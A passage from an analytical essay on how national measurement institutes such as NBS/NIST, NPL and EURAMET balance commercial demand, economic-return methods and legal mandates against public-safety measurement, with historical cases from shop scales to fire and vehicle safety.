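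In 1995, a private company took over the running of NPL, and the government eventually took it back. Pethica, who was NPL's chief scientific adviser while the company ran it, still described it as a publicly funded laboratory in *National Physical Laboratory* (2008). A change of manager doesn't necessarily change who pays for the measurements, and the argument about demand depends on who pays.

### Electricity first in Washington

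Before 1901 the American government's measurement office could check standards of length and mass but had to send many electrical instruments to Germany and England. On his first day in Charlottenburg, Carhart was embarrassed to find that the Brooklyn Navy Yard had asked the Germans to calibrate electric lamps, a product he regarded as American. According to NIST's *Founding the National Bureau of Standards (1901-10)*, a chapter of Cochrane's official history, the need for electrical research dominated the case for a new bureau. Its first director, the physicist Samuel Stratton, therefore treated finding someone to lead that work as his most pressing task. He chose Edward Rosa, whose division became the strongest in the bureau within ten years.

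The electrical industry obviously benefited, but so did others. Almost every household electricity meter depended on a comparison with a standard resistance and a standard cell, so a more accurate ohm helped both the power company and its customers, as an accurate scale helps both buyer and seller.

A Visiting Committee of five reviewed the bureau's work each year and reported to the government. Its first members were the chief metallurgical engineer of Bethlehem Steel, the chief electrical engineer of General Electric, the presidents of two universities and a physics professor. Each was picked to represent an interest, such as manufacturing, electricity or technical education. None represented workers, consumers or the state officials who inspected weights.

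One line of the laboratory's work can be traced to this committee. In 1905 the American Foundrymen's Association handed the bureau its programme of standard irons, an early kind of reference material for foundries. Albert Colby, a Bethlehem Steel engineer and secretary of the Association of American Steel Manufacturers, then suggested doing the same for steel. The next year his association asked the bureau for 17 kinds of steel. The work was useful, and the samples won high praise. But a worker who feared an unmeasured hazard in a steel mill had no similar way to reach the director.

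### The late decision of 1903

The bureau first belonged to the Treasury. In 1903 Congress created a Department of Commerce and Labor and nearly left the bureau out, apparently because most members saw the bureau as purely scientific. Late in the proceedings James Mann, a congressman from Illinois, urged the transfer, saying the bureau necessarily belonged in "a department primarily devoted to manufacturing and commercial interests".

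Cochrane thought the bureau's move out of the Treasury mattered a great deal. If it had stayed, he wrote, it might have become "a giant in precision measurement alone" and kept closer to the functions in its founding law. Instead, a series of energetic Secretaries of Commerce used it to bring scientific methods into factories, standardise parts and help American firms make goods the country had been importing. He found it remarkable that the bureau managed as much basic research as it did.

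His judgement, however, is about industrial help crowding out fundamental physics, not safety. A Treasury bureau that specialised in precision might have done even less about dangerous products. The transfer also can't explain where the commercial emphasis came from, because the Secretary of the Treasury had appointed the men from steel and General Electric in 1901, and the electrical programme was under way before anybody proposed the move. The new department seems more likely to have strengthened an existing tendency, though it is impossible to know by how much.

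### The government as the largest customer

Cochrane's figures show most clearly the growth of federal government demand, which neither premise mentions. In 1904 a federal purchasing office sent the bureau a shipment of light bulbs to test because bulbs were burning out so quickly in government buildings. The government was buying about a million a year. The bureau rejected three-quarters of the shipment, and other agencies soon began sending it paint, paper, ink, cement and instruments to test before they paid for them. The figures below combine Cochrane's totals and percentages. They don't separate industry from universities and private individuals.

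| Year | All tests | Government's share | Tests for government | Tests for everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1905 | 16,500 | 26% | about 4,300 | about 12,200 |
| 1910 | almost 50,000 | 70% | about 35,000 | about 15,000 |
| 1911 | over 80,000 | almost 77% | about 62,000 | about 18,000 |

Tests for outsiders rose by about half in six years, while tests for the government rose about fourteenfold. Some of the increase in government tests came after July 1910, when the bureau absorbed laboratories that had tested building materials for the Geological Survey. But two-thirds of the tests in 1908 were already for the government. The founding law did not include this work, and when a committee in Congress grew uneasy about the bureau's expansion, Stratton defended the work by pointing to the money the tests saved.

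At the American bureau, then, the steadiest requests came from the government as a buyer. Like the public, it wanted bulbs that lasted and paint that contained what the label promised. The bureau didn't publish brand names, but word spread about which firms had failed, and manufacturers came to ask how they could improve. The government bought only about 1% of the country's light bulbs, but Carhart, writing again in 1911, believed that its testing had raised the quality of the rest.

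The government asked for safety work where it was itself responsible for the danger. Institute staff tested a new cable for the lift in the Washington Monument, and the steamship inspection service had them investigate the hazards of carrying naphtha and celluloid as cargo. But federal purchasing offices cared mainly about how a product affected the government as its buyer, so they had little reason to ask whether a paint harmed the people who made it.

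In 1908 Stratton told Congress that nothing would make the bureau deteriorate faster than a flood of routine testing, and by 1909 testing had forced it to restrict its own research. Requests can therefore displace other work even when they don't come from firms, which weakens the case against having one institute serve both commerce and safety.

### The survey of 3,220 shops

The best evidence against the argument from demand is a project that Stratton and his colleague Louis Fischer largely started themselves. In 1901 Fischer visited cities in New York State to ask how they inspected shop scales. The answers discouraged him, and when he compiled every state's laws, he found them inconsistent and mostly inadequate. The bureau designed simple, cheap sets of weights for inspectors and found manufacturers to make them, but few states were quick to buy them.

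Stratton then invited state officials to Washington. His first attempt, in 1903, failed because states wouldn't pay the travel costs. Seven states and the District of Columbia sent people in January 1905. Some of them did not know where their official weights were. In one state the weights had burned years before, and nobody had provided the $550 to replace them. By 1907, 17 states attended the conference, and the officials the bureau had brought together asked for it to have more power to make state laws effective.

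The National Bureau of Standards couldn't enforce state law, so its director, Samuel Stratton, turned to publicity. In December 1908 he asked Congress for a special grant of $10,000, the first such request the bureau had made, and Congress approved it without question. Between 1909 and 1911 inspectors went to every state and tested the scales and measures in 3,220 shops. Many were wrong, and the errors favoured the shopkeeper with what Cochrane, in his history of the bureau, calls "remarkable consistency". Magazines and newspapers ran nearly a hundred articles on the story over the next two years.

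Readers who had never thought about shop scales now wanted something done. New Jersey passed the bureau's model law, and other states followed. States searched their basements for standards that the federal government had supplied about fifty years earlier and sent them to the bureau for checking. In 1913 Congress required sealed packages to carry their net weight, measure or count. New York's superintendent of weights, who was not a neutral judge, estimated that reform was saving consumers in his state $15 million a year. But Congress ignored a proposal for the bureau to certify all weighing and measuring apparatus sold in the country.

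Nobody in industry had asked for this survey, and the shoppers who gained from it were unorganised and often didn't know they were losing money. An institute inside a commerce department had set out to find sellers who cheated. This is strong evidence against the view that such institutes only respond to requests.

Several things made the survey possible. It was cheap, at about $3 a shop if the grant covered all of it. Congress paid, so Stratton didn't need a customer. During a wave of national reform, journalists who had been exposing trusts and corrupt politicians welcomed a new scandal with official figures. The shopkeepers it embarrassed were weak opponents because they were scattered, they had no seat on the Visiting Committee, and the bureau did not depend on them for work. Embarrassing a single determined manufacturer would have been riskier, as the dismissal of the bureau's director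 in 1953 suggests.

Many sellers probably welcomed the inspections too. An honest grocer loses business to a neighbour who sells fifteen ounces as a pound, and a firm that makes good scales can sell more of them when states start checking.

### Whether fraud can stand in for injury

Short weight resembles a safety hazard in that its victims are numerous and unorganised, and most of them don't know that anything is wrong. The survey is good evidence that a director with a modest public grant can act for such people before they know to ask.

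Commerce and safety differ in what has to be measured. Everybody already accepted the pound, so an inspector with brass weights could prove in a few minutes that a scale was wrong, without the groundwork that X-rays had required. The short weight was also the harm itself, whereas doctors still had to connect a reading in roentgens with injury.

The premise about requests concerns which measures an institute develops, but Stratton's inspectors were applying a measure that was centuries old. The survey therefore shows that an institute with a commerce duty can act against sellers without outside pressure. It does not show whether such an institute will develop a new safety measure that nobody has requested.

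Most of the early safety work seems to have dealt with familiar dangers that somebody with money or authority wanted investigated. Makers or users had reason to send in boiler plugs and clinical thermometers, an inspection service wanted to know about dangerous cargo, and work on fire-hose couplings followed a disastrous fire in Baltimore.

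## Economic return as a rule for choosing what to measure

Congress paid for Stratton's survey of shop scales without asking for an estimate of the return. Measurement institutes now usually have to provide one. Their economists compare a programme's estimated cost with its estimated value in money. If an institute chose its work by this comparison alone, it would fund a new safety measure only when somebody had put a price on the harm the measure might prevent. The choice would depend heavily on which benefits the economists count.

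### Why taxpayers pay for calibration

Suppose a new calibration method would cost $5 million to develop and would save each of 100 firms $200,000. Together the firms would save $20 million, but none would pay $5 million to save $200,000, and each would prefer to wait for another to pay. A government can pay once and let everybody use the method. Economists call such a method a public good because one person's use leaves just as much for others and it is hard to exclude people who haven't paid.

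Qureshi, Olokesusi and King (2026), in *A Summary of the Evidence for the Economic Impact from the NMS*, apply this argument to Britain's National Measurement System (NMS), the government programme that funds NPL and several smaller laboratories. A firm can benefit from NPL's accuracy without paying NPL, because that accuracy passes down the chain of calibrations. Nayak, Dias and King (2026), in *The Economic Impact of the National Measurement System Programme*, estimate that these calibrations reach more than 74,000 businesses, counting only the first tier of customers. Testing a particular product is more like a private good, because most of the benefit goes to the firm that orders the test.

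Governments have accepted the public-good argument for some time. *The Economics of Metrology and Measurement* (Swann, 2009) reviewed the economics for the British government, and Lambert (2010) used a summary of that review as the case in principle for public funding. *The economics of metrology* (Robertson and Swanepoel, 2015), a paper for the Australian government, gave the same argument as one reason all major economies support measurement institutes.

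This argument applies to safety as much as to commerce, and perhaps more, because 100 firms could form a consortium and share the cost, whereas a million tenants at risk from fire could hardly do so. Any bias towards firms must arise later, when economists decide whose gains to count.

### Three ways to state a return

Net present value is the total of a project's benefits minus its costs, after reducing later amounts to reflect the fact that people prefer money sooner. If $B_t$ and $C_t$ are the benefits and costs in year $t$, and $r$ is the discount rate, then

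$$\text{NPV} = \sum_t \frac{B_t - C_t}{(1+r)^t}$$

The benefit–cost ratio is discounted benefits divided by discounted costs. The social rate of return is the discount rate at which the net present value is zero, counting benefits to everyone and not only to the investor. NIST's senior economist, Gregory Tassey, wrote a guide to these calculations. SSTI's *NIST Releases Guide for Economic Impact Analysis of R&D* presented the guide as a step towards more uniform methods.

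The choice of economic measure can reverse the ranking of two projects. In 2001 NIST had estimates for a voltage standard and for a way of controlling which employees can open which computer files. The voltage standard had a social rate of return of 877% and a benefit–cost ratio of 5, while the file-access method had a rate of return of 44% and a ratio of 109. The rate of return is higher when benefits arrive soon after the spending, but large benefits that arrive much later can still produce a high ratio.

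Discounting matters for safety because protection can take a long time to arrive. The first American federal controls on radiation came about 25 years after the roentgen. Nayak and colleagues use the British Treasury's discount rate of 3.5%, at which a benefit of $1 million in 25 years counts as about $423,000 today. At 7% it counts as about $184,000. According to NIST's *Toward a Standard Benefit-Cost Methodology for Publicly Funded Science and Technology Programs*, economists who studied one of the agency's grant programmes used the 7% rate, and none of them counted benefits for more than ten years, a limit that would have excluded any benefit from the radiation controls.

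### What NIST has studied

NIST has run economic impact studies regularly since 1992. Its reasons included informing its managers, showing the people who set its budget what society gets in return, and meeting a legal requirement for performance data. It also used the studies to support strategic planning. They are therefore one influence on its choices, rather than a rule that it must choose the project with the highest economic return.

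NIST (2009) lists 16 studies from 2000 to 2010, with an average benefit–cost ratio of 47. These are some of them:

| Project | Year of study | Benefit–cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to computer files (second study) | 2010 | 249 |
| Reference materials for sulphur in fossil fuels | 2000 | 113 |
| Fire simulation | 2001 | 101 |
| Reference materials and calibration under a traceability programme | 2002 | 21 |
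| Standards for exchanging product data | 2002 | 8 |
| Voltage standard | 2001 | 5 |
| Cholesterol reference materials | 2000 | 4 |

The average is misleading because five projects had ratios above 100 and the other eleven had ratios of 21 or less. The median is 8.5. The sample was also not random, because NIST chose projects it thought had affected industry.

Only two of the 16 studies, those on the fire simulation and the cholesterol materials, clearly concern safety or health. The 21 earlier studies, which go back to 1981, add two more, on a system for evaluating fire safety in buildings and on reference materials for radioactive drugs. That makes four out of 37. A more generous count would also include the sulphur materials, work on alternative refrigerants, and the traceability programme, which helped firms comply with regulations, bringing the total to seven, or about a fifth.

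These counts cover only the work NIST chose to evaluate, so they don't measure how much safety work it does. The benefits it listed do show what its economists looked for: lower compliance costs for the fire safety system, higher productivity and lower transaction costs for cholesterol, and better product quality for radioactive drugs. In the later set of 16, NIST based its estimates only on industries that had received its results directly. The fire simulation's ratio of 101 therefore presumably reflects savings to its users in industry and excludes any benefit to people who escaped a fire.

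NIST has also used economics to look for measures that don't yet exist. ExecutiveGov reported on four of these studies, all about manufacturing, in which economists identified five to ten technical barriers to each technology. They estimated that removing the barriers to advanced robotics and automation would save $40.1 billion a year. Such a figure is a strong argument for a new programme, but NIST could only have produced it after deciding to study manufacturing.

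Economists can also ask whether the government developed a measure more cheaply than firms would have. NIST set out this "counterfactual" approach in a planning report that covered 17 of its impact analyses. The approach works well for measures like a voltage standard, which firms would otherwise have to build. It is harder to apply to a test for a hazard that no firm wanted to measure, because there may be no realistic private project for comparison.

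### An invented choice between two projects

An example with invented figures shows how much a project's economic return depends on what economists count. Calibration project A and safety test B each cost $2 million a year. Project A saves firms $10 million a year. Test B saves firms nothing, but it could prevent 20 deaths a year if a regulator adopts it.

If only firms' savings count, A has a ratio of 5 and B has a ratio of zero. Now suppose that the economists value each prevented death at $13 million and think there is a 30% chance of adoption. B's expected benefit is then

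$$20 \times 13 \times 0.3 = 78$$

or $78 million a year, and its ratio is 39.

| What economists count | Ratio for A | Ratio for B | Higher ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' savings only | 5 | 0 | A |
| Savings and deaths, 30% chance of adoption | 5 | 39 | B |
| Savings and deaths, 3.8% chance of adoption | 5 | 5 | Neither |

The two projects tie when B's expected benefit is also $10 million. If *p* is the chance of adoption, that happens when

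$$20 \times 13 \times p = 10, \qquad p \approx 0.038$$

So B is the better project if the chance that a regulator adopts it is more than about 4%. A compliance cost to firms of $50 million a year would raise that threshold only to about 4.8%. At a 30% chance of adoption, B is still better with a far lower value placed on a prevented death, down to about $1.7 million.

The estimate of deaths prevented is the weaker part of the calculation. If the test would prevent two deaths a year instead of 20, B's expected benefit falls to $7.8 million and A ranks higher. An institute may not know which number is right, because it often needs a measure of the hazard before it can estimate the harm. Before the roentgen, for example, nobody could have calculated how many injuries a dose limit would prevent. An institute that follows the rule can therefore reject a measurement because the harm is too uncertain,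 even though the measurement would reduce that uncertainty.

### How Britain prices its programme

Nayak and colleagues set out the business case for the NMS in the government's 2025 Spending Review. The programme costs about £100 million a year. They divide its effects into measurement infrastructure, innovation, research and knowledge transfer, and assign a monetary value only to the first two.

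The estimate for infrastructure is based on a hypothetical closure of the laboratories. Firms would have to send instruments abroad for the most precise calibrations, and about a third of those now using such calibrations would settle for basic ones. Measurements would become less certain, so inspectors would wrongly reject 0.35% of good products instead of 0.30%. Firms would test less because testing would be less worthwhile. This would save £317 million a year, but the economy's output would fall by £1.1 billion. The net loss would be £783 million, or £9.79 per pound of the £80 million the programme cost in the years the model covers.

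The £1.1 billion is lost output, and wrongly rejecting a good product is a cost to its manufacturer. Bad measurements can also let a dangerous product pass inspection, but an injury to its user would not appear in this figure.

The innovation estimate is based on 429 firms that NPL supported regularly. It multiplies their extra jobs by the extra pay per job, then allows for profits and for benefits to other firms. This adds £2.13 per pound of public money. The whole programme returns about £10.90 per pound, after the pound spent is subtracted.

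The same estimates of benefit give very different returns depending on which costs are counted. The benefit–cost ratio, which counts firms' spending as well as the government's, is 2.94 for the whole programme and 2.22 for a partial cut. If the only cost counted is the department's spending after NPL has paid its rent, the average return is 12.79.

Nayak and colleagues describe their rates of return as lower bounds because the calculation leaves out effects on health, the environment and resilience. A lower bound is reasonable for judging whether the programme as a whole is worth its money. But it is a poor guide to choosing between projects, because leaving out health barely changes the estimated value of a project that helps a factory and may remove nearly all the estimated value of one that protects patients.

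The business case also compared three budgets. For the largest, about 29% above current funding, Nayak and colleagues assumed that the extra money would produce benefits only by supporting innovation in firms, at least in the short term. The average return was £8.71 per pound, lower than for current funding, the option submitted to the Treasury. If NPL had used some of the increase to develop a new safety measure, the calculation would have left out that measure's benefit to the public.

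This calculation concerns the size of the programme and can't rank the projects within it. Qureshi and colleagues describe four national challenges for the programme's work: prosperity, environment, health, and security and resilience. They also list 14 indicators for judging results on prosperity, health and the environment. Health is therefore an official aim of the programme, even though the business case assigns it no monetary value.

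### Whether economists could count safety

A defender of these methods can point out that the definition of a benefit–cost ratio does not exclude safety. An economist who can estimate how many deaths a measure would prevent can add the value of preventing them to the total benefits, as in the invented example.

British work shows that the health benefits of better measurement can be estimated. NPL and hospital physicists worked to make radiotherapy doses more consistent, and between 1995 and 2015 the variation in dose fell from 0.8% to 0.4%. Qureshi and colleagues report that NPL's economists combined a model of tumour control with a model of side effects, and estimated that 15 more prostate cancer patients a year had successful treatment without serious side effects. Converting this to money would only require multiplying by a value per patient. At a hypothetical £1 million each, the benefit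 from this one kind of cancer would be £15 million a year, about 15% of the whole programme's budget.

Economists at NPL estimated that its greenhouse gas services saved the equivalent of 0.51 million tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2016 and 2020, worth £67.8 million. They traced this benefit through NPL's invoices for those services. The same method can't trace the benefit to a person who avoids an injury because of a better test, since that person didn't buy anything from NPL.

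The usual surveys have the same limitation. NPL's 2023 survey covered businesses that use the laboratories, and 920 of them attributed a combined £500 million of sales to innovations that would have failed without the laboratories' help. In a 2025 survey of hospitals, companies and universities, 88% of users called the laboratories' support beneficial, but the survey captured benefits to patients only as reported by the organisations that treat them.

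A safety benefit also usually depends on other people. NIST can develop a fire test, but a state or city has to put it into a building code, builders have to follow the code, and an inspector has to check that they did. Each step reduces the expected benefit and makes it harder to say how much of the result is due to NIST. By contrast, a manufacturer that buys a better calibration can use it the same week and report what it saved when surveyed.

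On the evidence from NIST and NPL, the defender is right about what the method allows, but economists at both institutes have mostly counted firms' gains. It is much less clear that this has changed what the institutes measure. NIST did many of its studies after the projects had started or finished, partly to defend its budget, and a director could value fire research while citing semiconductor work to impress Congress. Legislatures can also order safety work regardless of its calculated return. The effect is most likely on discretionary spending, where a project with a large estimated return has an advantage over one whose benefits nobody has estimated.

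### Europe's two-stage competition

European institutes, including PTB, also compete for research money that depends less on a calculated return. According to EURAMET's *Metrology Partnership Call 2026*, the European Union and participating countries expect to spend €690 million on a joint programme from 2021 to 2027. Each year's call sets themes, and anybody can propose a research topic under one of them. Some topics are selected, and groups of laboratories and other organisations then bid to carry them out. Outside referees (84 for the 2025 call) rank the bids, a committee recommends a list and EURAMET's board approves it.

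The themes protect some subjects from direct competition with others. The 2025 themes included health and regulation. EURAMET's *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2025 Regulation*, which gives the results for all four themes, shows that health and regulation accounted for 12 of the 24 funded projects. About 44% of their topics won funding, compared with 50% under the other two themes. The funded projects include work on airborne particles, methane leaks, radiation emergencies and medical electrical equipment. An association of measurement institutes that also serve industry can evidently direct a large share of a call to public protection when the themes require it.

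Some of this work has commercial customers too. Most of the funded health projects concern diagnosis or treatment, and their results will be useful to companies that make drugs and scanners. One topic that was purely about protection, requirements for testing radiation dosemeters, attracted no bids. EURAMET's *Selected Research Topics (SRTs) for Metrology Partnership Call 2022 Digital Transformation* records that European laboratories had already won funding for related work on dosemeter standards in the 2022 call, so the lack of bids doesn't show that they neglected the subject. But choosing a topic isn't enough if no group of laboratories wants to work on it.

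Two topics on benchmarks for AI also failed to win funding in 2025, one of them on data about diseases of the nervous system. The other, EURAMET's *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence*, called for ways to state the uncertainty of an AI system's output and to measure its accuracy and robustness. EURAMET said that a lack of generally accepted metrics was delaying technical standards for testing AI under the European Union's AI Act. It expected to pay at most €2.6 million for the project. Bidders had to show that their results would improve either industrial capability or people's quality of life, so a safety benefit could qualify without a commercial one. But EURAMET also expected strong involvement from industry. Half of the topics under the same theme failed, so the rejection is weak evidence of any bias against AI safety.

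The 2026 themes are industry, fundamental science, written standards and a research potential theme that helps less developed institutes. The change from health and regulation was at least partly planned, since calls rotate between subjects. But INRIM (2025), Italy's measurement institute, recorded a request to align the 2026 and 2027 calls with the European Commission's new priorities. EURAMET's *Strategic importance of metrology research* (2025) argued that a successor programme was needed for competitiveness, control over critical technologies, and support for policy on matters such as climate and health. It added that measurement science should serve defence as well as civilian needs. If the next programme has no separate theme for health or regulation, safety projects will have to compete directly with projects that promise new industrial products.

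## Legal duty: safety measurements ordered after accidents

A legislature can order an institute to measure a hazard even if nobody has calculated what the measurement would be worth. But legislators often act only after a disaster, so an institute that waited for their orders would usually start too late to protect the first victims. The American record on fire hoses, clothing, cars and buildings partly fits this pattern. The German record fits less well, because the institute there has permanent legal duties that keep some protection work going between disasters.

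Legislators can order an institute to investigate, write a test, or approve products. An investigation has to find out why something failed or how serious a danger is, as NBS later did for cigarette fires under the Cigarette Safety Act. A test has to give regulators and firms a procedure they can use. Approval requires the institute to examine each new model before the maker can sell it. Investigations end with a report and test-writing usually ends when the test is published, but approval work continues for as long as firms bring out new models.

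### Six hundred fire-hose couplings

In February 1904 a fire in Baltimore burned for 30 hours and destroyed 1,526 buildings. Fire companies came from other cities by special train, and most found that their hoses didn't fit Baltimore's hydrants or one another. According to NIST's official history of the period, the city never ran short of water, and its fire chief thought he could have flooded the burning district with enough nozzles.

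Insurers and fire-protection engineers had been calling for a standard hose coupling for more than 25 years, with little success. Shortly after the fire, a Baltimore steamship line asked the Secretary of Commerce for help with the hoses on its ships, and the request reached NBS. The work therefore began at a company's request rather than by order of Congress. The bureau presumably paid for it from its ordinary budget, since it didn't ask Congress for special funds until 1908.

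That autumn some dead leaves caught fire on the bureau's own grounds. The night watchman found that the hoses from its two buildings wouldn't connect to each other, and the fire had to be stamped out.

The bureau collected more than 600 sizes and variations of coupling from across the country. In 1905 the National Fire Protection Association, with the bureau's support, chose the most serviceable coupling already in use as the national standard, along with an adapter for the others. Thousands of towns had to agree on the same screw thread, but anybody could already measure one, so there was no new quantity to define. This is partly why the process took only about a year.

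Neither the association nor the bureau could make a town buy new equipment. By 1914 only 287 of 8,000 cities and towns, or 3.6%, had couplings and hydrants that met the standard. Of the 897 cities that had agreed to adopt it by 1917, only 390 had put it into service, and the total in 1924 was only 700. Many towns changed only after a serious fire of their own. In 1964 firefighters in a county next to Baltimore were still dealing with two kinds of hydrant thread.

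### A flame test that safe-looking cloth could pass

Congress passed the Flammable Fabrics Act in 1953 to get rid of "torch sweaters", which burned unusually easily (Wright 2003, "Center for Fire Research in the 70s", in *Building and Fire Research at NBS/NIST 1975-2000*). The law required a simple flame test from an existing voluntary standard, which drew on earlier work at NBS.

The sweaters disappeared, but by the 1960s firms were selling new fabrics and researchers were finding new dangers. In 1967 Congress extended the law to all clothing and household furnishings and divided the work among three agencies. The Department of Commerce, mainly through NBS, would do research and write the tests and standards. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare would investigate injuries and deaths, and the Federal Trade Commission would enforce the rules.

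The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Flammable Fabrics Amendments* (1971) records a September 1970 hearing on the programme's progress. The main witness was Myron Tribus, the Commerce Department official responsible for NBS. In the programme's first year, the bureau spent $65,000 from its regular budget because Congress had not yet funded the work. When Tribus took office in April 1969, the programme had four people working on it and its national advisory committee had never met. By the time of the hearing, the programme had 20 full-time staff and had spent about $550,000 in the previous financial year.

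Much of the money for that growth came from other work. The president's budget had requested an extra $2.25 million for all the bureau's programmes, including $150,000 for fabrics. Congress granted an extra $550,000 in total, but NBS still increased its spending on fabrics by $242,000, and Tribus acknowledged that other worthwhile programmes got less as a result. He had reason to emphasise this, since he was asking for more money and a national commission had criticised how the law was being enforced. Even so, an institute inside a commerce department had moved money towards safety once it had an order and a superior who cared about it.

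The research showed why an existing test can be misleading. In the usual procedure, a technician held a strip of cloth upright in a frame and applied a burner flame to it for 12 seconds. When NBS tried this on a treated cotton flannel of a type intended for children's nightgowns, the cloth went out once the burner was removed. After only 3 seconds of flame, however, the same cloth kept burning on its own. During the longer exposure, the burner had used up the oxygen the cloth needed to burn. This happened only with cotton that contained too little flame retardant, and properly treated cotton resisted both flames.

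The bureau considered adding a 3-second exposure before the 12-second one. Tribus said that without this research the department would have encouraged firms to make fabrics that passed the existing test but didn't protect people.

NBS also needed to know how people were getting burned. By September 1970 it had received 708 detailed case reports from the health department. Some came with samples of the burned garments, which staff could put through a laboratory test to see whether the results matched what had happened. In clothing fires, young children were three and a half times as likely to die as the rest of the population, so the bureau gave priority to children's nightwear.

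The department issued its first new standard, for large carpets and rugs, less than three years after the 1967 amendment. NBS had developed it with the carpet industry. It covered carpets that spread flame from a small source, but it did not reproduce the air currents in corridors and stairwells or deal with smoke and toxic gas.

The spending authority in the 1967 amendment expired in June 1970, before Congress had renewed it. The programme continued, and NBS planned to spend $813,000 over the next year. In 1972 Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission and made it responsible for the fabrics law. NBS handed over its analysis of burn accidents but kept the work on tests, and the commission was to pay for any help it requested. This kept the technical work going but separated the people who wrote the tests from the people who studied the accidents, although Tribus had told Congress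 that each depended on the other.

### Brake fluid, seat belts and tyres

Car makers had little commercial reason to ask for measurements of crash safety. According to the Federal Highway Administration, Ford advertised a car with many safety features in 1956, and when it didn't sell, the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches.

Congress ordered a standard for brake fluid in 1962 and one for seat belts in 1963. NIST's *Technological Triumph*, a chapter from a later volume of the official history, describes how NBS produced them. The brake-fluid standard met a 90-day deadline and covered properties such as boiling point, viscosity, corrosion and the effect on rubber. The seat-belt standard took a year and included tests of the strap, the metal parts and the whole assembly. NBS started both from existing Society of Automotive Engineers standards, and the seat-belt standard was essentially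 the same as the society's. The law didn't require car makers to fit belts, but any they did fit had to meet the standard.

Neither law named an agency to check products on sale. In September 1964 the bureau's director, Allen Astin, advised the Commerce Department's general counsel that the department should not inspect and police industry. He said the department wasn't equipped for it, and that policing was "in conflict with the services to industry" it provided. He wanted future laws to assign inspection to a regulator such as the Federal Trade Commission.

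This is unusually direct evidence that a director saw the double duty as a constraint. But Astin's objection was to inspection and didn't extend to measurement. NBS agreed to test brake fluids that people complained about and to arrange for regular samples. Astin also asked for a new centre for vehicle safety standards before Congress had passed the law that would make one necessary.

That law came in 1966, when more than 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* had blamed known design flaws in cars, and it became a best seller after the public learned that General Motors was investigating Nader's private life. The book and the scandal were the immediate trigger for the law, although the deaths had been accumulating for decades. Congress soon moved responsibility for the law to a new Department of Transportation, which paid for a vehicle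 safety laboratory at NBS from 1967.

Paul Brown, who ran the laboratory, described its work at a 1991 symposium (NIST 1992). One problem was that crash-test dummies didn't move like people. With the air force, the laboratory put human volunteers on a sled and stopped it abruptly, with forces up to those of a 17-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier. The volunteers wore lap belts alone in some tests and with shoulder harnesses in others. Staff then repeated the tests with dummies to see how the dummies' design should change. The government later cited the volunteer results to justify requiring shoulder harnesses.

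Tyres were more difficult. The 1966 law required a system of quality grades, which was supposed to be in operation by 1968. The laboratory chose to grade treadwear, grip on wet roads and resistance to heat. Convoys of cars drove a fixed route on public roads in Texas, and staff measured the treadwear with a laser after each day's run. They found that they could compare tyres after 800 miles of breaking in and another 6,400 miles of driving. The tyre industry opposed any grading and fought the rule to the Supreme Court. Brown attributed the government's victory largely to the laboratory's technical work, and noted that one of the companies most opposed to the grades was by then using them in its advertising.

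In March 1972 the Department of Transportation took over the laboratory and its professional staff. Lawrence Kushner, a former deputy director of NBS, considered this a classic case of the bureau starting work for an agency that lacks technical staff, building it up and handing it over when the agency is ready. Such transfers make it hard to judge an institute by its current programme, because some of the safety work its staff began will have moved elsewhere.

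The time these standards took seems to have depended less on the number of deaths than on what already existed.

| Standard | What existed at the start | Time to the first standard |
|---|---|---|
| Brake fluid | An engineering society's standard | About 3 months |
| Seat belts | An engineering society's standard | 1 year |
| Fire-hose couplings | Hundreds of couplings in use | About 1 year |
| Carpets | General flame tests, but little research on the hazard | 2 to 3 years |
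| Tyre grades | A test wheel, but no grading system and a hostile industry | Longer than the two years Congress allowed |

Brown credited the Texas treadwear procedure to the laboratory under the name it took in 1972, so the procedure probably came years after the 1968 deadline. A short deadline works well when a good test already exists. Otherwise, it gives an institute a reason to adopt whatever test industry already uses, which can go wrong, as the nightgown flannel shows.

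### Eight laws and not enough money

In the second half of the 1960s, NBS had to carry out eight new laws, most of them about public safety. Until then it had worked under essentially one law, the one that founded it. Congress did not provide funds to match the new responsibilities. At a budget hearing in 1967, Astin said he had moved about $1 million to them from existing programmes, but they needed more than $7 million. The bureau's permanent full-time staff fell by about 200 in the five years after 1965, partly because the government was restricting employment.

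By 1968 Astin was telling Congress that these transfers had "seriously hurt our longer established programs". Safety orders were displacing some of the bureau's older work on measurement, the reverse of the usual worry about a double duty. But Astin was also trying to get a larger budget, and not all the new laws were about safety. Some called for work on computers, reference data and whether the country should go metric.

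According to NIST, NBS itself sought at least two of the eight laws, the Fire Research and Safety Act of 1968 and the law on reference data. Because an institute can request an order from Congress, a count of orders will exaggerate how much of the initiative came from outside.

Even permanent duties can lose attention when a government's priorities change. In 1988 Congress told NIST to do more for American competitiveness. In 1991 NIST's director, John Lyons, told the symposium that the institute's health and safety assignments were very important but that it was "very easy for them to get lost". He said it was hard to get officials who were worrying about trade and industry to think constructively about health and safety. Lyons could still give this work some protection, and he made health, safety and the environment one of his three goals for the institute.

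### A standing duty to study fire

Congress gave NBS a broader and more lasting duty in 1974, when it created a national fire agency and a fire research centre at the bureau. It acted after a national commission reported that fires were killing almost 12,000 Americans a year and costing the country more than $11 billion, not in response to any single fire. The research listed in the law covered almost every aspect of fire, from the chemistry of burning to the psychology of arsonists.

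The list was only an authorisation, so the centre's managers had to choose what to study. They worked backwards from the ways fires usually killed people, which they called fire scenarios, and looked for points where somebody could intervene. They aimed to provide the technical basis for halving the country's fire losses within a generation. Some staff objected that halving losses depended on other people's decisions, but the managers thought Congress was paying for fewer losses, not publications.

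This exercise also showed the managers which measurements were missing. Toxic smoke was the main cause of death in fires, but there was no standard test for the toxicity of the gases that burning materials release. There were also no small laboratory tests that reliably predicted how a full-sized fire would behave, so researchers often had to build a room and burn it. A general duty let an institute look for unmeasured hazards without waiting for a disaster involving each one.

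The duty has also lasted. Gann, Hayes and colleagues, in *A Legacy of Fire Safety*, reviewed 50 years of work under the 1974 law and concluded that NIST had fulfilled its responsibilities effectively. NIST published this review of itself, so the conclusion is weak evidence of quality, but the review shows that the programme continued after the political concern that created it had faded.

An institute with a standing duty can still miss gaps. NBS had worked since its early decades on fire endurance, the length of time a column, floor or wall can keep carrying its load or holding back a fire. Testers heat the part in a large furnace along a set curve of temperature against time, and building codes require ratings of, for example, one, two or four hours. By the 1960s the bureau's fire researchers considered this work mature. Large buildings that followed the codes rarely burned down.

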